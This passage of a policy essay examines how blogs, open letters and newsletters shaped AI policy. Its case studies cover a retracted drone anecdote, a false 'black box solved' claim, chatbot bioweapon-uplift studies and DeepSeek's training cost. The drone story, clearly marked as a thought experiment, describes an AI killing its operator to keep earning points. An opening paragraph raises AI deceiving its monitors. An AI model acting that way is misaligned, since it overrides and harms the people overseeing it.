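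Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the assumption that a more intelligent system must become uncontrollable. People control powerful technologies by restricting what those technologies can access, monitoring them and building in safeguards, and the two expect much of people's future work to consist of controlling AI in these ways. They therefore favor policies that make society more resilient over policies that keep powerful models in a few hands. An alignment researcher would answer that these safeguards may fail against a system that can deceive the people monitoring it. The disagreement depends largely on whether monitoring can keep up as systems become more capable.

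The international report lists Kapoor in its writing group and Narayanan among its senior advisers, so both men had access to the official process. The report also has a section on building societal resilience. Their roles and this section are weak evidence that the essay influenced the report, because both men were already well known and many other people recommend resilience.

The report cites a survey by Alexander Bick and colleagues to show that Americans have adopted AI faster than they adopted the internet. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor used the same survey to argue that adoption was slow, since 40 percent of adults had used generative AI in August 2024 but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Both readings were fair, but use has grown a great deal since, so the early figure for hours is no longer a good guide.

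Marc Andreessen's essays reached people in power more directly. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), he dismissed fears that AI would kill people and called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. He wanted companies to build as fast as possible and open-source AI to spread freely. He also warned that large companies would use people with sincere fears about AI to obtain rules that kept out competitors. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he opposed.

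The Trump administration's policy closely resembles this programme. Its Action Plan supports open models and American dominance, and Vance said in Paris in 2025 that when large incumbents ask for safety rules, officials should ask who benefits. Vance may not have taken that argument from Andreessen, since economists had warned for decades that companies use regulation against rivals, and Vance had worked in venture capital. Andreessen also donated to Trump's 2024 campaign effort and advised on appointments. His ideas clearly reached officials, but they could have done so through his meetings and donations even if he had never written an essay.

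Researchers who study AI's present harms used the same channels. On 31 March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, published a blog statement against the letter calling for a pause. They argued that the letter distracted from harms that companies deploying AI were already causing. They asked for transparency about training data and synthetic media. The EU AI Act requires some of both, but the Commission had already proposed rules on synthetic media in 2021, so those rules can't have come from the statement.

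Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist in this camp who later criticised Open Philanthropy's network, co-authored the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022. It covered discrimination, privacy and people's right to a human alternative. Like Ball, he put his ideas into a non-binding official document.

Present harms have since become less prominent in texts on frontier AI. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act's discussion of systemic risk mentions discrimination and disinformation along with control. Early drafts of the Code also listed violations of fundamental rights among the main risks, but the final list of four does not, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*. Companies must still consider such violations when they look for further risks. The international report dropped bias,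 privacy, copyright and environmental damage from its scope in 2026, with the stated aim of complementing other assessments, including the work of a new United Nations panel.

These texts make alignment ideas look more dominant than they are, because governments wrote them specifically about the most capable models. Ideas about present harms have done better in laws on employment, privacy and consumer protection, which apply to far more companies. Illinois's ban on employers using AI in ways that discriminate took effect in January 2026, two years before the state will require frontier developers to publish a safety framework.

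## Effects on the accuracy of policy decisions

An idea can be easy to write into law even if it rests on a false claim, so informal writing can influence officials without leaving them better informed.

Nobody can directly measure how accurate a government's beliefs about AI are, but an outsider can check six things about a claim that officials used. Is it true? Are its sources independent of one another? Did their authors disclose what they stood to gain? Did officials hear from people who disagreed? Did the claim reach officials in time to be useful? If the claim was wrong, did the correction reach the people who had acted on it? A claim can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. For example, a social media thread usually arrives sooner than a parliamentary inquiry's report, but the inquiry will probably have heard from more sides.

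The four claims below date from 2023 to 2025. All were false, or misleading in the form most people repeated, but only the first began as a blog post.

### The simulated drone

*Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, a post by Robinson and Bridgewater on the Royal Aeronautical Society's blog, covered the society's May 2023 conference in London on the future of air combat. It included a story from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. Hamilton said that a drone in a simulation earned points for destroying missile sites, but its human operator sometimes told it not to attack, so the drone killed the operator.

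By 1 June news sites were reporting the simulation as a real event, and DroneXL (2023) attributed it to "official statements". On 2 June the society announced on X that it had updated the post, according to Business2Community. Aviacionline reported that Hamilton had told the society's magazine that he "misspoke" and that the simulation was only a thought experiment. According to the correction, reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, "real or simulated".

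This was about as good as corrections get, because the original speaker made it within days and the society added it to the original post, where anyone following a link would find it. The programmer Simon Willison, who had quoted the story on his blog, added the correction to the quotation (Willison, 2023). There is no sign that any government acted on the story. The story's logic was also sound, since it is a violent version of the off-switch problem that Soares and colleagues described in 2015. But a minister who cited it would have been wrong about what had been observed.

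### The "black box" letters

People call AI models black boxes because researchers can inspect every number inside one and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. On 3 November 2023 Andreessen Horowitz published an open letter to President Biden, signed by Yann LeCun and the games programmer John Carmack, among others. The letter stated that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm used the same sentence in written evidence to a House of Lords committee.

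*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, quotes the sentence and a reply from Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the inside of models. Nanda wrote that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the sentence was false. The website promotes a book that calls for a halt to superintelligence, so its publishers have their own reasons to attack the firm. But in June 2024 Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter, and both he and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, admitted that the sentence was wrong.

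The sentence supported the firm's conclusion that open models were trustworthy. If researchers could read a model's reasoning, governments would have less cause to worry about who could download it. *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* also made better arguments for open models, such as that they let academics work without the restrictions of companies' own platforms.

The Lords committee had already published its report when Carmack and Casado admitted the error. The committee recommended a "nuanced approach" to open and closed models, with rules that supported competition, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. The firm would have liked much of this, but so would many other witnesses, and there is no evidence that the false sentence persuaded anyone on the committee.

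The problem is still unsolved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), whose co-authors included staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sets out what researchers could not yet do. Nanda, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that his team's job was to try to understand "these mysterious black boxes".

### Open models and bioweapons

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and gave advice on obtaining them. Soice and colleagues concluded that such models would make pandemic viruses widely accessible. But no comparison group used a search engine, so the exercise could not show how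 much more the chatbots helped than one would have.

Senators Ed Markey and Ted Budd introduced two bills on AI and biological threats on 18 July, according to the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2023). *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, a press release from Budd's office, cites the student exercise as a finding that chatbots can help untrained people "to develop viruses", although the students did no laboratory work. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Threats Like AI-Aided Bioweapons Confound Policymakers* states that the students "could design a deadly new pandemic outbreak in an hour", but the viruses that the chatbots named already existed.

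That September the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a paper arguing that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. A pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, checked every citation about biological risk in the paper and posted the results on LessWrong in November as *Propaganda or Science*. Some of the cited work was speculation, and its authors had said so. Some was Anthropic's summary of tests whose data nobody outside the company could see. The only experiment on the question was the MIT exercise, which other policy papers also cited.

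1a3orn proposed that evidence of danger should show both that a model supplies information people can't easily get elsewhere and that a lack of information is what stops them from making a weapon. 1a3orn also traced much of the cited work to one funder, Open Philanthropy. The funder had given at least $5 million to the Centre and about $1.4 million to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation where two of the exercise's authors worked.

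Readers then corrected 1a3orn, pointing out that the Centre's paper had not called for a ban on existing models and said so in a footnote. 1a3orn had also presented four policy experts' comments as a sign that the paper was well regarded, but all four were its co-authors. One of them accepted the criticism of the citations. A co-author of a follow-up study agreed that, without a comparison group using only a search engine, the study could not show that current open models increased the risk.

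The hardest disagreement was over secrecy. A SecureBio employee replied that biosecurity researchers can't publish some of their best evidence because it might help an attacker. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants a law passed on secret evidence must be beyond reproach in the evidence they do show. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest that someone with security clearance and no stake in the answer should review the secret evidence.

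None of this seems to have reached the two senators. When they reintroduced one of the bills on 11 February 2025, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2025) described the exercise in the same words as before. Both releases also date a study of AI-designed toxic compounds to 2019, although it came out in 2022. The mistake probably did little harm, because the bill only asked the health department for a strategy, which a cautious government might want even if the evidence was weak.

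In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published a study that compared people using AI with people who had only the internet, and neither found a clear benefit from AI. Both studies tested planning and finding information, not laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a large trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory attempting tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the other group, though the AI group got further on most intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62,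 so AI may not have helped.

By then AI was much more useful for work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. AI also does well on questions about practical laboratory problems. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes a 2025 test on which OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists.

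In November 2026, SecureBio's newsletter published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans 2026), a new analysis of the laboratory trial. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who had requested the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41 percent instead of 21 percent. Bad advice from the models therefore explains part of the disappointing result, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. SecureBio has an interest in the risk being real, but the notebooks are better evidence than anything available in 2023.

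Open models have nearly caught up with closed ones. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's open model of August 2025 scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese open model. The report concludes that neither model gave material help, but the trial was very small and one participant's result was an outlier.

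1a3orn was right about the evidence in 2023, but the original claim about the danger may still prove correct. Nobody has yet repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models.

### DeepSeek's $6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3 in December 2024 and published its training cost. CSIS's *DeepSeek*, from a Washington think tank, explains the calculation. Training took 2,788,000 hours of chip time, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

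2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek stated that its figure of about $6 million for training its V3 model covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. Most people ignored the caveat when the company's app became popular in the US a month later. NBC DFW reported that many in the technology industry and on Wall Street were focused on "a single number: $6 million". Many also wrongly attributed the figure to R1, a newer DeepSeek model.

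By 27 January 2025 the investor Gavin Baker had called DeepSeek's $6 million training figure wildly misleading on X, Fortune (2025) reported. He wrote that a lab could train such a model for that amount only if it had already spent hundreds of millions on research. A few days later SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. Sacks, then the AI czar, cited the SemiAnalysis report on 31 January and called the figure "highly misleading", according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar flags report questioning DeepSeek's cost of developing AI models*.

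The larger figure can mislead too. DeepSeek shared those chips with its parent company, a hedge fund, which used them for trading, and DeepSeek also needed them to run its app. Their purchase price covers all of these uses over the chips' lifetime, so it isn't comparable to the cost of another company's training run. Comparing one final training run with another is fairer, and by that measure DeepSeek's was cheap. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for the largest version of Llama 3.1, roughly eleven times as many as DeepSeek used, on somewhat better chips.

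In Congress, the figure mostly strengthened existing positions. Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* reports that lawmakers and companies proposed tighter export controls, more federal investment and lighter regulation. All three had supporters before anyone in Washington was discussing DeepSeek. The most serious error would have been to conclude that export controls were pointless because good models no longer needed many chips. CSIS rejects that inference.

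| Claim | First published | Official use | Correction | Whether it reached officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone killed its operator | May 2023 | None known | 2 June 2023 | No decision to correct |
| Black box problem solved | November 2023 | Evidence to a Lords committee, which reported in February 2024 | Admission in June 2024 | Too late for the report |
| Chatbots help novices develop viruses | June 2023 | Senators' press release, July 2023 | November 2023 | Apparently not, since the release of February 2025 repeats the claim |
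| DeepSeek's model cost $6 million | December 2024, with a caveat | Debate in Congress, January 2025 | By 27 January 2025 | Yes, by 31 January |

Corrections seem to spread fastest when someone powerful wants to share them. Sacks had good reason to publicise a report that made DeepSeek's achievement look less impressive, because DeepSeek competes with the American companies whose lead he was defending. A senator's staff had no similar reason to revise an old press release.

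### Why repetition misleads

An official who reads the same claim in five documents will naturally trust it more than if she had read it once. How much more she should trust it depends on whether the documents could have been wrong separately. Suppose that *n* documents each estimate the same quantity, that the error in each has variance σ², and that the errors in any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

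(σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of *m* fully independent documents would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent documents that the *n* are worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With five documents and a correlation of 0.8, *m* is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. More documents of the same kind add little because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.25 here, so even a hundred of them are less useful than two independent documents.

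If each estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points, an official who assumes the five are independent will expect their average to be off by about 4.5 points. It will typically be off by about 9.2, so she will be roughly twice as confident as she should be.

The policy papers that relied on the MIT exercise had a correlation close to 1 on that point, as did some of the politicians who repeated false claims about SB 1047. Nobody knows *r*, and the only way to estimate it is to trace the citations. A shared funder is a reason to check for correlation, but doesn't prove it. Open Philanthropy also funded the institute whose researcher wrote a paper that 1a3orn cited in support of the opposing argument.

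### What informal writing does well

Bloggers and newsletter writers made many of the corrections in these cases. 1a3orn pointed out the missing comparison group nearly three months before RAND and OpenAI published studies that had one. SemiAnalysis took days to produce a cost estimate that a journal would have needed months to review. Rodriguez and colleagues used a newsletter to correct a formal trial. Readers corrected 1a3orn under the post, where later readers could see both sides.

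Some informal writers have also been right early. In a 2021 scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted controls on chip exports more than a year before the US imposed them. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, posted in November 2024 that DeepSeek had far more chips than people thought, two months before the US government took an interest, though his count remains an estimate. The forecasts behind von der Leyen's 2025 claim also proved more accurate than the older date she contrasted them with.

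These examples are a biased sample, because people remember the early posts that were right and forget the rest. Nobody has counted how often forum writers were early and wrong. Public corrections help only the readers who see them, and Vance had read *AI 2027* before it was revised.

### Delays and errors in the formal routes

The Lords inquiry is a useful comparison because it dealt with the same subject in the same period. The committee called for written evidence at the start of July 2023 (Computer Weekly, *Lords begin inquiry into large language models*). It published its report on 2 February 2024, and the House debated it on 21 November (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024), after a change of government.

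The inquiry also took evidence from interested parties. It accepted Andreessen Horowitz's submission, including the false sentence. The investor who writes Air Street Press gave evidence on the economic benefits of AI alongside people from IBM, BT and a start-up, then published his notes in his newsletter. He later praised the report for rejecting "the safety panic". The committee heard other witnesses in other sessions, and anyone can look up who they were, which is not possible with a group chat.

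Public consultations are easier to manipulate. When the US Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that broadband companies had funded a campaign responsible for 8.5 million of them.

Careful research can be out of date by the time it is published. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026, which is quick for a study of that size, but companies had already replaced the models it described. Officials who act before such a study is ready will be relying on something less careful, whether it comes from a blog or a lobbyist.

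### Practices that might help

Disclosing sources is the easiest remedy. The senators could have added a note to their press release, similar to the asterisks in the International AI Safety Report, explaining that the MIT finding came from a one-hour exercise with no comparison group. Disclosure is not enough by itself, since DeepSeek published its caveat along with its figure and people repeated the figure without the caveat. Offices would also need to recheck old claims before reusing them, which a dated list of sources would make much easier.

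Forecasting records can help officials decide whom to believe. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), to predict the laboratory trial's results before they were known.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
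|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. The groups were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Even the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate, but it had no measurable effect. After the participants saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak fell slightly and moved closer together.

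A standing scientific panel can answer a question in weeks because its members are already appointed. The EU's panel can also formally alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, but the panel is too new for anyone to know whether it improves decisions. The forecasting results suggest that such a panel should include people who are good at prediction as well as specialists in the subject. It would also need members who don't already sit on the other bodies that officials consult, or its advice would add less than it seems to.

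AI-written text makes all of this harder. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024 AI had written or edited up to 24 percent of the text in corporate press releases and nearly 14 percent in those of the United Nations. The share is probably higher now. A chatbot can help an aide find a study's weaknesses, and an aide who asked one about the MIT exercise might well have learned that it had no comparison group. But if five organisations draft their briefings separately with the same model, the briefings may share its mistakes, and the footnotes won't show that the mistakes have a common source.
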